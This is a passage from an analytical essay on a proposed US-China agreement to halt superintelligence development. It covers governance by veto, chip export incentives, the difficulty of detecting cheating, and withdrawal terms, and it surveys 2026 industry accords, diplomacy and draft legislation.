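An Executive Council would govern the agreement. It would begin with two members, the United States and China, and might later admit others. It would act by consensus, and either member could veto the decisions of the technical body that runs inspections and maintains the rules. Both powers would therefore have to consent to loosening the limit or permanently tightening it.

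The one exception is that, if waiting would be dangerous, the head of the technical body could change the training limit, the size above which governments must declare a cluster, or the boundaries of banned research. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it. This is a weaker form of Weitzman's idea that restraint should be easier than expansion.

Like the IMF's 85% threshold, a veto protects whatever rule is already in place. Scher and colleagues would start from a strict limit, so a veto would at first favour caution. But the same limit would allow more capable models as methods improved. They cite an estimate that the operations needed for a given level of ability fall by a factor of three each year. If the research ban failed completely, after four years 10²⁴ operations would produce a model that takes about 8 × 10²⁵ now. Either power could then keep the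 rules lax by refusing to tighten them.

Other countries would have no vote. They could attend a review conference every three years and recommend amendments, but amendments would take effect as soon as the Council agreed on them, without the ratification that the ozone treaty requires.

### Joining, cheating and leaving

Access to chips is the main inducement for outsiders to join. Sales of AI chips to members could carry a presumption of approval, while sales to non-members would face a presumption of denial. This works better than a trade penalty on unrelated goods because a country that refuses to join also loses the means to race. Such restrictions are feasible because the Dutch company ASML makes all the most advanced lithography machines and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced logic chips. China is the main exception because it is developing its own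 supply chain.

Outsiders that kept trying to build superintelligence would face sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or military strikes on their data centres. Members would promise not to treat a justified strike as aggression.

The rules are weakest against the two founders, China and the United States. A surprise inspection needs the Council's consensus, so either country could block one on its own territory. It could also block a finding that it had broken the agreement. Scher and colleagues rely instead on permanent inspectors at declared sites and on each power's own intelligence services. Any member could take protective action alone if it had credible evidence of cheating, but few governments would want to bomb a data centre in a country with nuclear weapons.

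Cheating could also be fast. On the paper's assumptions about chip speed, a data centre with 100,000 H100s would pass the banned threshold in under three hours, and a run a hundred times larger would take about twelve days. Scher and colleagues discuss destroying the chips, which could lengthen a cheater's preparations to a decade or more, but decide that the chips' peaceful uses are too valuable. Inspectors would have to be inside the data centre to detect cheating, whereas in the geoengineering case D can detect E's cheating from the temperature alone.

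A member may withdraw on twelve months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. During that year it must hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its advanced chipmaking equipment, and afterwards it may still face protective action. A small country might comply, but a superpower that had decided to race would probably not give up the chips it needed, and the draft has no way to force it to. Scher and colleagues suggest possible additions that would make the promise to disarm much easier to believe, such as kill switches that members place in each other's clusters, or chips that stop working unless several governments keep renewing their licences.

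### Would both powers want it?

Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for their agreement does not exist. They propose starting with smaller steps, such as hotlines and advance notice of large training runs. They also admit that the agreement would give up the American lead in AI, though that lead is not large. They estimated in 2025 that the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months after a unilateral American pause.

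Critics doubt that a government would give up a race it might win. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, from If Anyone Builds It, replies that no country would rush ahead if it understood the danger. The race example supports this reply, but only for governments that share the fear. Both sides race when the danger from each racer lowers each builder's payoff by 2. If it lowered the payoff by more than 8, holding back would be the better choice whatever the rival did. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how dangerous governments believe superintelligence to be, and better voting rules or payments would not settle it.

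Some people who accept the danger still object to the research ban, because they think capable models are needed to learn how to make AI safe. Scher and colleagues allow exceptions for safety evaluations but doubt that early AI systems could solve the problem or be trusted to try. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* proposes an alternative, Plan A, in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes it as an arms control deal that lets both countries take time to become confident in their systems without fearing that the other will cut corners. Plan A would win support more easily than a halt that might last decades, but it would need equally good monitoring.

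Waiting has a drawback in either case. Scher and colleagues assumed that existing models could not do much to advance AI research, so inspectors could concentrate on training. That assumption is already out of date. In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that its Claude models had led 26% of its research and development work in August. A new agreement would probably have to control what people do with existing models as well as training.

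### What governments and companies have agreed

On 29 September 2026, six companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that they promised internal controls, independent audits and board oversight. *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (ANI, 2026) uses the phrase "morally binding", meaning that nobody can enforce the accord in court. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Audits could make a later agreement easier to monitor, but the accord does not limit what anyone may build.

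The American and Chinese governments are discussing AI but have not agreed on any limits, and nothing they have announced is binding. Axios reported in September that they had announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. After meeting President Xi in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed. The US Treasury secretary added that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no such agreement in any written statement.

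Britain wants to go further during its 2027 G20 presidency. In a statement from the Prime Minister's Office on 30 November, Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The compact is still only a proposal, and although the G20 includes both superpowers, it works by consensus and its declarations are not legally binding.

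Companies might try to slow down together without waiting for governments, but competition law makes this risky. Ya Libnan's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reports that shares tied to AI fell worldwide when leaders of some of the largest AI companies called for a slower pace in September. Days later, according to the Associated Press, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the leaders' public statements amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. The claim is unproven, but antitrust law is binding, unlike the accord. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow waiver for safety talks.

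A law that applied to every developer would make such a waiver less necessary, because companies would not have to agree on a pace among themselves and none would lose ground to an American rival by obeying. Senate negotiators have discussed a duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The draft would also override state AI laws, so it could remove some existing protection. Even a strict American law would leave Chinese developers free to continue, and Congress would be reluctant to pass one without some assurance about what they would do.
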